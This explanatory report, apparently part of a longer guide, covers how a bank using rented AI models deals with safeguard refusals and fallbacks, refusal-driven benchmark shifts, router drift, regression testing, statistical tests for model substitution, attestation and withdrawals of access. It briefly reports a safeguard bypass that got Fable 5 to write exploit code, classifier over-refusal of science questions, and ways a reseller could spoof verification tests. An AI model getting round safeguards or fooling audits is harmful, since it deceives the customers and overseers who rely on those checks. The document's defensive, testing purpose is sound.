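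A bank could set off the provider's checks without expecting to. For example, its drafting prompt might ask for a field called "reasoning" so that auditors can follow the decision. Anthropic lists this kind of field among the common causes of reasoning-extraction refusals, and recommends asking for a short explanation or the evidence instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A drug company's loan application could therefore set off the biology classifier through its business plan, even if the bank's own instructions mention only lending.

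A customer can have Anthropic retry refused requests on another Claude model. The customer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the refusal category, but Anthropic doesn't publish the full list of which model it uses for which category. Naming the model is safer for the bank because it can test that model in advance. Requests refused for reasoning extraction have no recommended fallback, so the bank would have to change its prompt.

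The retry has limits that matter to an orchestrator:

- It responds only to a classifier's refusal. If Fable is overloaded or down, the customer gets an ordinary error, so this feature doesn't replace the fallbacks that protect against outages.
- If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal back.
- After a fallback, Anthropic may send later turns of the same conversation directly to the replacement for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that normally shows a handover, and the orchestrator has to read the model name and the usage record.
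- Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output, namely those for biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction. A faulty prompt that the orchestrator keeps retrying can therefore cost money without ever producing an answer.

In the apps, switching between models is still automatic unless the user turns it off. Biology requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 currently go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, so a user who knows a fallback happened must still check which model answered.

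### What the safeguards did to Fable's benchmark scores

When a classifier blocks a test question, the tester must decide whether to count it as a failure, accept the answer from Opus or leave the question out. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, collects results from testers who made different choices.

| Test and tester | With Opus 4.8 answering flagged tasks | Without Opus 4.8 |
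| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index, Vals AI | 75.14% | 74.92%, refusals counted as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56%, refusals counted as failures |
| Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis | 64.9 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, its own evaluators | 22.0% | 22.8%, only tasks Fable handled alone |

On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap means Fable refused about 75 questions that Opus then answered correctly. Only 19 of the questions are about biology, so most of the refused ones were probably about chemistry. On the Vals Index, which tests economically useful work, the gap was 0.22 points.

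On questions like GPQA's, an operator that turns the fallback on can expect to score about 93%, and one that calls Fable alone can expect about 56%. Neither figure measures what Fable's weights can do without the classifiers. The Vals Index is closer to the bank's work than graduate chemistry is, and on that index it hardly matters whether the fallback is on.

Artificial Analysis published only blended scores. Fable fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and still came first. It also came first on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions.

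On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, Fable sometimes handed over to Opus halfway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate on tasks that the safeguards diverted was 17.6%. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but that share would give an overall pass rate of 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. The effect of the diversions is uncertain because the figures may be based on different definitions of a refused task, and the diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with.

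Some testers had trouble telling which model had done the work. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a log event outside the answer, so they had to search the logs for it. The evaluation tool from UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, now lets a tester name fallback models. If the tester names none, the tool records the refusal with its details.

These scores also go out of date when Anthropic retunes a classifier. The June result on GPQA is weak evidence about Fable 5 after the August update, even though the weights were the same. A provider's table may also report scores for a model that most customers can't use. Vonk points out that in the table Anthropic released with Fable 5.2, the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable column belong to Mythos 5.2.

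### A router that nobody retrained

Suppose worker A succeeds on 80% of a certain kind of task and worker B on 75%, so a router sends all 1,000 of each day's requests to A. Then A's provider changes something, and A's success rate falls to 65%. The router keeps choosing A because its scores still reflect the old measurements. A now completes 650 tasks a day, while B would complete 750, so the router causes 100 avoidable failures a day until someone measures the workers again.

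Fugu's selection head has this weakness because it was trained on past success rates. A router that keeps updating its scores does better, but it can still be slow to react. If it averages A's whole history, and that history contains 10,000 requests at 80%, A's average falls below 75% only after another 5,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, that takes five days and causes about 500 avoidable failures. If the router averages only the last 500 requests, it switches after roughly 170, or about four hours. With the shorter history, however, a run of bad luck can push A's average below B's when nothing has changed.

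The router can also miss an improvement. If B's success rate rises from 75% to 90% while A gets all the traffic, the router won't detect the change because it gets no new results from B. Always sending 5% of requests to B solves this. While A is still better, this loses 2.5 successes per 1,000 requests and provides 50 new measurements of B each day.

All of this assumes that the operator finds out quickly whether a task succeeded. With software, it can run the tests. The bank won't know for years whether the bakery repays its loan, so it has to rely on an earlier measure, such as how many corrections the loan officer makes to each draft.

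### Regression tests, staged upgrades and records

A regression test runs a fixed set of old cases through the system and compares the results with earlier ones. The bank could reuse the 200 old files with planted errors that it prepared to measure its reviewers. It should send them through the same gateway, with the same instructions and settings as live work, because a direct call to the model would miss changes elsewhere in the system. It should track correct answers, refusals, length, cost and whether the next step can read the output, a check that would have caught GPT-4's formatting marks in 2023.

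The tests are cheap compared with the damage they can prevent. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a file with 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 24 cents, so running all 200 costs $48. The bank can afford that every week, and again whenever a provider announces a change. A large set of files makes a real decline easier to tell from chance, because a fall from 80% to 65% produces 30 more failures among 200 files but only three among 20, which could easily be chance.

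When the bank chooses to upgrade, it can do so in stages. It first sends copies of real requests to the new version without showing the results to the loan officer. If the results are good, the new version handles a small share of live files, then a larger one, while the old version stays available in case of trouble. The bank has to test the whole workflow, because a better extraction model that writes "€320k" where the old one wrote "320000" can break the calculation in the next step.

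This takes time, and the bank must finish before the provider retires the old version. If the bank processes 20 applications each working day, a 5% share gives the new version one file a day. Sixty days' notice contains about 40 working days, so the new version would process only about 40 files, too few to detect anything but severe problems. The bank should therefore do most of its testing on old files and start when the new version comes out, without waiting for the retirement notice.

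Finally, the trace should contain both the model name the orchestrator requested and the one returned in the response. The bank should also record the cloud it used, the version of its own instructions, and any refusal category or fallback entry. If the loan officer later finds a cluster of poor assessments, the engineers can check whether Opus wrote them in Fable's place or whether they were all written after an update.

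The operator could not have detected the September 2025 serving faults or the hidden safeguard of June 2026 from the returned model name, because the name was still accurate when the answers got worse. To look for such changes, the operator can only compare new answers with earlier ones, using regression tests or statistical tests designed to tell one model from another.

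## How can a caller test which model is answering?

Statistical tests for telling models apart compare two sets of answers to the same requests. A caller can check for drift by collecting both sets from one endpoint on different dates. To check for substitution, it collects one set from the suspect endpoint and the other from a reference endpoint that it trusts to serve the right model. The same model can answer the same request differently each time, so the caller has to judge whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

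Suppose that in March and again in June, the bank asks its drafting model 100 times for a random number from 1 to 10. Models don't pick evenly, and their biases differ. In March, 60 of the replies are 7, and in June 40 are. A permutation test can show how easily chance could produce this gap. The bank pools all 200 replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 100, and compares the number of 7s in each group. Over thousands of splits, the gap is 20 or more in only about 0.7% of them. That share is the p-value, and one this low suggests that something about the endpoint has changed.

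If the bank flags every p-value below 5%, about 5% of its checks will raise false alarms even when the endpoint hasn't changed. That is tolerable for a check every few months, but a bank that checks every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year.

Statistical power is the probability that a test flags a real difference of a given size. With 100 replies on each side, the bank would detect a fall in the share of 7s from 60% to 50% only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly 80% of the time with 400 on each side. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces power unless the bank pays for more requests.

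*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), the usual point of comparison in later work, applies this reasoning to whole answers. The test compares two sets of answers, measuring the similarity of any two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character. If one model wrote both sets, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them. Suppose answers match in 40% of positions within the first set, 42% within the second and 30% across the two. The test statistic is then 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.22, whereas a single source would give about zero. A permutation test checks whether 0.22 is too large to be due to chance. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models.

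### Watching one endpoint for changes

Some endpoints return more than text. With each token, they also return the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates, expressed as logarithms (50% becomes −0.69, and 5% becomes −3.0). If the probability of a word drops from 61% to 45%, the model may well still choose that word, but the returned number changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this:

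1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request many times. The numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests and on different chips.
3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier requests, and again over the later ones. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
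4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the requests between the two groups to see how often chance produces a result as large.

If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in March and −0.8, −0.9 and −3.6 in June, the absolute differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and the statistic is their mean, 0.4.

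One such request an hour costs 14 cents a year at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used. Model equality testing, with 25 prompts and answers of 50 tokens, costs $146 a year at the same frequency. The bank could easily afford either, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor hundreds of endpoints.

Log-probability tracking was both cheaper and more sensitive than model equality testing. The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, some changed by only one step of further training. They measured how often each test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%. Log-probability tracking reached 91.5% and model equality testing 67.0%. A quiz of 100 algebra questions reached 87.8%, close enough to log-probability tracking that their ranking is uncertain, but the quiz would cost $332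 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They used a high threshold, flagging a change only when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so the count alone doesn't show that these models change more often, but the rate of changes per endpoint suggests that they do. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure account for 11.3 of the 42.8 endpoint-years observed and three of the changes, or about 0.27 changes per endpoint per year. The other providers, which mainly host open-weight models, had about 1.08. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

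These changes remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter. Providers can also make the check more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, although the check needs only one.

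*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a test that needs only the model's output text. It uses border inputs, which are short prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The caller sets the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but a border input can produce either of the two, because rounding and small fluctuations in the computation tip the result either way. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

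The caller finds border inputs by sending many random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most production endpoints. The caller then samples each border input 50 times to record its normal behaviour and compares later samples with that record.

If a caller checks a single border input that has two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model gives the same token in all *n* new samples with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ. The caller would then wrongly conclude that the other token has disappeared. This happens 25% of the time with three samples and 0.2% of the time with ten. Chauvin and colleagues took only three samples per check, but they averaged the results over five border inputs and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

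On altered open-weight models, B3IT reached 90% on the same scale as before, for about $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing cost $67 a year and reached 88%. In live use, B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The sample consisted of cheap endpoints, so this rate probably doesn't apply to the leading closed models. One of the changes matched a notice in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger, newer one. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because on two of Amazon's endpoints the researchers couldn't see the model's first token, which belonged to reasoning that Amazon didn't return.

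An operator that checks constantly also needs to combine many results without accumulating false alarms. The Stability Monitor system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with e-values, which are scores whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. One standard formula turns a p-value *p* into the e-value 1/(2√*p*), and the operator can multiply the e-values of independent checks. If nothing has changed, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. For example, p-values of 1%, 4% and 6.25% become 5, 2.5 and 2, which multiply to 25. The third check would not be significant on its own at the 5% level, but it raises the product from 12.5 to 25.

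Each check by Stability Monitor takes 800 requests of a few tokens each. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software or lower numerical precision on the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In real use, it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. The model was still the same, but Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. All these monitors detect that an endpoint behaves differently, but the operator has to find out why.

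### When a substitute answers only some requests

A reseller that wants to save money can send some of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from the honest model, *R* the distribution from the substitute, and ε the fraction of requests that the substitute answers. The customer then receives answers from the mixture

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

A service dilutes a model when it answers some requests with a different one. The share of requests answered this way is ε, which is 0 for an honest service and 1 for complete substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test designed to detect dilution and estimate ε. The caller asks for short random strings, such as digits or coin flips. A classifier trained on labelled answers from known models scores how unusual each string is for the advertised model,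 and strings above a set score count as atypical.

Suppose 5% of the honest model's answers are atypical, compared with 65% of the substitute's, and the suspect endpoint gives 23%. The estimate of ε is how far the observed rate has moved from the honest rate towards the substitute's:

(0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.30

So about 30% of requests seem to go to the substitute. From sampling error alone, the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points with 80 requests and ±7 with 400. If the caller doesn't know which model the substitute is, it can get a lower bound on this share by assuming that all of the substitute's answers are atypical, which gives 0.18 / 0.95, or about 19%.

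The number of requests needed depends on how often the honest model gives atypical answers. If it practically never does, a single atypical answer is strong evidence of substitution. In that case, if 5% of requests go to a substitute that gives atypical answers 65% of the time, 93 requests produce at least one atypical answer with 95% probability. But if the honest model gives atypical answers 5% of the time, the caller has to detect a rise from 5% to 8%, which takes about 720 requests to do with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate. Halving the share of requests sent to the substitute then roughly quadruples the number needed. IRIS estimates the rates of atypical answers in a small pilot and fixes the number of requests before it contacts the suspect endpoint.

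Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on answers from 17 models that they reached through OpenRouter, mixing real answers to imitate a dishonest gateway. With 30% dilution and 80 requests, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. When the classifier had never seen the substitute, the power was still 0.78. These averages cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard to separate, mostly because the two models were closely related or the honest model's answers were not distinctive. If IRIS missed all 54, its average power would fall to about 0.68. These pairs matter because a reseller looking for a cheap substitute might well pick a smaller model from the same family as the advertised one.

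A flag is also weaker evidence when cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints dilute their traffic by 30%, a test with IRIS's error rates would flag about 43 of them and about 16 of the honest ones, so roughly a quarter of the flags would be wrong. The caller should repeat the test with new requests before accusing anyone.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most directly useful test for a bank that buys closed models through a gateway. The caller asks five multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as picking a letter or a colour, 50 times each. For each question, it compares how often each answer appears with the frequencies in stored answers from the provider's own endpoint, then combines the five p-values into one. The trial covered 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. For the four examined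 in detail, the test was right in more than 99.5% of cases when the endpoint served only the claimed model or only a substitute. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the stored reference cost at most 96 cents.

### A different model or different settings?

Miao and colleagues also changed the settings while keeping the model the same, and their test still often rejected it. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) or a shorter output limit, caused rejections in up to 31% of audits for Claude and more often for some other models. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer directly or in lower case, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. The test can therefore wrongly suggest that a gateway has swapped the model when it has only added a harmless instruction of its own.

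Hosts often add hidden prompts. Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts that each model's official message format should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the host had inserted a hidden prompt. To measure how added prompts affect model equality testing, they added system prompts to five open-weight models without changing the weights. The test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials, including three in which the added prompt was a single space.

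With the AgentProv test, a caller can tell models apart by the tools they choose. The caller describes a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that would do the job equally well under different names. Models have stable preferences among such tools, probably from their training, and a hidden prompt seldom changes them. With 20 tasks and 50 answers to each, AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. It raised one false alarm in the 15 trials with added prompts (7%), but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%.

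This insensitivity can also make AgentProv miss partial substitution. When Wang and colleagues mixed the real model, GPT-4o, with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv caught the mixture if GPT-4o answered 40% of requests or fewer, but accepted it at 50%. IRIS would suit an operator worried about dilution better, because it is built to detect much smaller fractions of substituted requests.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to detect dilution without flagging legitimate settings. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights and runs the model on its own computer to measure how surprising each reply is. A different temperature or an added prompt tends to shift this measure for all the replies, whereas a substitute makes a few replies stand out. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the replies look normal on average, then counts those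 that still look very unusual. This count is compared with a limit worked out from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For one model with short replies, the limit was seven unusual replies in 200.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 10% dilution and 200 requests, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The weakest result was for long replies when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, which the test almost never detected regardless of the number of requests. The test also tolerates only the settings that the auditor included. When Mei and colleagues left out hosts' repetition penalties, it flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

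This table shows which of the tests the bank could run on the closed models it rents.

| Test | What it can show | What it requires | Use on a closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | A change over time | Log probabilities | Only if the provider returns them |
| B3IT | A change over time | Border inputs and a visible first token | Sometimes; hidden reasoning can prevent it |
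| Stability Monitor | A change over time | 800 short requests per check | Yes |
| IRIS | Substitution and the share of traffic affected | A trusted endpoint for the same model | Yes, when buying through a third party |
| Five multiple-choice questions | Substitution | A trusted endpoint for the same model | Yes, when buying through a third party |
| AgentProv | Substitution, with more tolerance of hidden prompts | A trusted endpoint and tool use | Yes, when buying through a third party |
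| API-TAIL | Dilution, with tolerance of known settings | The model's weights | No |

### What audits of resellers have found

The highest published failure rate comes from shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 of these services. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the study tested eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed verification. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open-weight model.

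The 45.8% figure shows that a bank that buys Claude or GPT at a discount from an unknown reseller runs a serious risk of getting a different model. The figure is rough even for shadow APIs, since one dishonest service can account for up to eight of the 24 endpoints. It does not cover the endpoints of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it is weak evidence about established gateways.

Results for a large gateway look much better, at least for OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine of these models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints, and all nine passed. AgentProv can miss a substitute model that serves up to about half the traffic, so this is good evidence against complete substitution but weaker evidence against partial substitution.

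For open-weight models, the verdict depends on what the auditor counts as a difference. AgentProv accepted seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints for such models, while model equality testing accepted one of the nine. Nobody outside the hosting companies knows which of these verdicts are right. Five of the nine had extra input tokens that suggested a hidden prompt, and model equality testing rejected all five. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that Gao, Liang and Guestrin flagged may therefore run the advertised model, but with an added prompt or with weights stored less precisely. A customer may still object to either change.

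Differences between hosts are normal. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare companies that host the same open-weight model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and low-level software. Leshin and colleagues found that hosts also vary in stability. In November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint for its own model, Kimi K2, showed no change, while the one at the hosting company DeepInfra triggered an alarm at almost every check.

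### What the tests miss

When the bank buys Claude through a gateway, it can compare the answers with those from Anthropic's own endpoint. If it buys directly from Anthropic, it has no independent reference and can only compare new answers with earlier ones from the same endpoint. That can show whether the model has changed since March, but not whether it was the advertised model in March. If the provider had been answering some of the bank's requests with a different model from the first day, every later comparison would look normal.

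Tests can also miss a change that affects few requests. One of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if affected answers could always be told apart from normal ones, the bank would need about 375 requests for a 95% chance of getting an affected answer. In that incident, follow-up requests also tended to return to the same servers, so a monitor could have kept reaching unaffected servers while other customers got bad answers.

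Changes that affect only certain topics are even harder to detect. Questions about random digits would never have triggered Fable 5's hidden safeguard against frontier model development. To find such changes, the bank has to test with material that resembles its real work, and the 200 old loan files suit this better than any of the generic tests. The loan files are less sensitive to small changes in the model, so it makes sense to run a cheap monitor every hour and test with the loan files when the monitor raises an alarm.

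A dishonest provider could also recognise the tests. Few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for a random digit 80 times, so a reseller could pass only those requests to the real model. It could also train a cheap model to imitate the expected answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small model on a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed the test on tasks it had trained on but failed on new ones, which suggests that auditors should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. API-TAIL is harder to recognise because it works with ordinary questions. Providers also take a risk when they give testers special treatment, because being caught would hurt them more than an undisclosed update, as Chauvin and colleagues point out.

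### Proof that needs the provider's help

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for providers to make their model names easier to check, using the reasoning summaries that many services already display. A trusted auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. If an unmarked 200-token summary would contain about 60 words from the list, a summary with 90 is very unlikely to be unmarked. Only the auditor, who holds the list, can count these words.

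In tests on small open-weight models, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method caught on average between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject. Answer quality hardly changed. However, the mark is in the summary, so the provider could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Rewriting the summary can also remove the mark. The most successful forgeries passed 63% of the time. For a bank, the method would be useful mainly with a provider that cooperates but whose claims the bank wants to check.

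Attestation could provide stronger proof. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware, and the chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes) of the software and weights loaded there. The chip signs the hash with a key certified by its manufacturer. The customer's software then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the provider has published. If the protected software also signs each answer, a gateway can't replace an answer without invalidating the signature. The provider doesn't have to reveal the weights.

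The bank would then know that the weights behind today's answer are exactly those behind last month's. That would settle the question of dilution for a single answer, whereas statistical tests need hundreds of requests. But a hash doesn't show that the weights are any good, or that they belong to the model the provider names. It also covers only what is inside the protected area, so the provider can change a safeguard classifier or hidden prompt outside that area without affecting the hash. Attestation would not have prevented the compiler fault of September 2025, because the chip would have correctly signed for the faulty software.

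Attestation mostly burdens the provider, which needs hardware with a protected mode, usually loses some speed, and has to publish a new hash with every update. Publishing hashes is awkward for a company that changes its serving software often. Zhang, Sun and colleagues add that such checks can conflict with a provider's privacy, safety or commercial interests. It is unclear whether any leading provider offers attestation to ordinary API customers for its closed models, or at what price. The bank should assume that attestation is unavailable until a provider supplies a signed statement that the bank's own software can verify.

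A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show mathematically that a particular model computed the answer, so the caller does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. These proofs are still far too slow for this use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models the bank rents. Another method, TOPLOC, requires far less computation, but it also depends on the provider's cooperation.

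## Who can withdraw a worker, and what does replacing it cost?

A bank may lose access to a model even if it can prove which model answered its requests. The provider can withdraw the model, a government can forbid its sale, and the cloud company or gateway that passes on the bank's requests can stop doing so. The bank's own compliance department can also rule a model out, for example because the provider keeps customer data for too long.

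Standard contracts give the operator little protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service. It can also suspend access without fixed notice, for instance if it believes the customer has broken its rules, if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. For most other claims, the terms exclude the cost of buying a substitute and cap damages at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. If the bank's drafting model costs 24 cents per file and handles 20 files each working day, a year's fees come to about $1,200.

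An intermediary adds its own terms to those of the model providers. Sakana AI's *API Platform Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to end a customer's contract for any reason with 15 days' notice.

| Who ends access | Notice | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, by retiring a version | Usually weeks or months | Anthropic's 60-day policy |
| Provider, by cutting off a customer | Sometimes only days | Windsurf, June 2025 |
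| Government | Possibly none | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Cloud company or gateway | Depends on its contract | Sakana AI's 15-day clause |
| The operator's compliance rules | The operator decides | A bank that forbids suppliers to store loan files |

### Commercial cut-offs

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the Claude model capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, the maker of a programming tool, with less than a week's notice. News reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf turned to other companies that host Claude, and it let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought it in July.

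That September, Anthropic also stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it doesn't support. An operator whose ownership changes, or is expected to change, can therefore lose a worker even if it uses the model as before.

The bank is unlikely to be cut off because it doesn't compete with any AI company. An orchestration company is at greater risk. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building a competing product or reselling the service without its express approval, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies the same restriction to customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud. Sakana AI advertises Fugu as a match for Anthropic's best models, and Fugu uses a Claude model as one of its workers. Sakana AI presumably has Anthropic's approval, but Fugu's customers have no say in how long that approval lasts.

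### The export-control order of June 2026

The fastest withdrawal so far came from the US government. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control order covering Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

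A working nationality check would have kept American customers online, but it would not have helped the European bank, because nearly all its staff are foreign nationals under US law.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it wanted the order lifted. If they are right, an operator can't tell which worker is at risk of being withdrawn by asking which model has uniquely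 dangerous abilities.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. This group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for customers who bought it from Anthropic. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer, with no date given.

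The risk remained after the controls were lifted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

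The suspension lasted 12 working days. At 20 applications a day, a bank that relied on Fable 5 for drafting would have built up a queue of 240 files, so waiting, as advised for a technical outage, would not have worked. If a loan officer needs three hours to write an assessment by hand, clearing the queue would take 720 hours.

In practice, few operators were this exposed. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the bank could have moved to Opus 4.8 under the same contract. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and an operator that tests new versions on old files first would still have been using the previous one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig identifies systems that automatically adopt the newest model as especially exposed. The June case is strong evidence of how quickly a worker can disappear, but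 weaker evidence of what it costs to lose one that a company has used for a year.

### Restrictions on other models and customers

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI first offered the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said that no permission was required or granted.

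Nobody lost an existing worker this way, but between 26 and 30 June, operators looking to replace Fable 5 could buy OpenAI's newest model only if they were among the approved companies.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affects a narrower group. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In early March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, explains that the designation requires the US military to stop using Claude and bars defence contractors from using it for government contracts.

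The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

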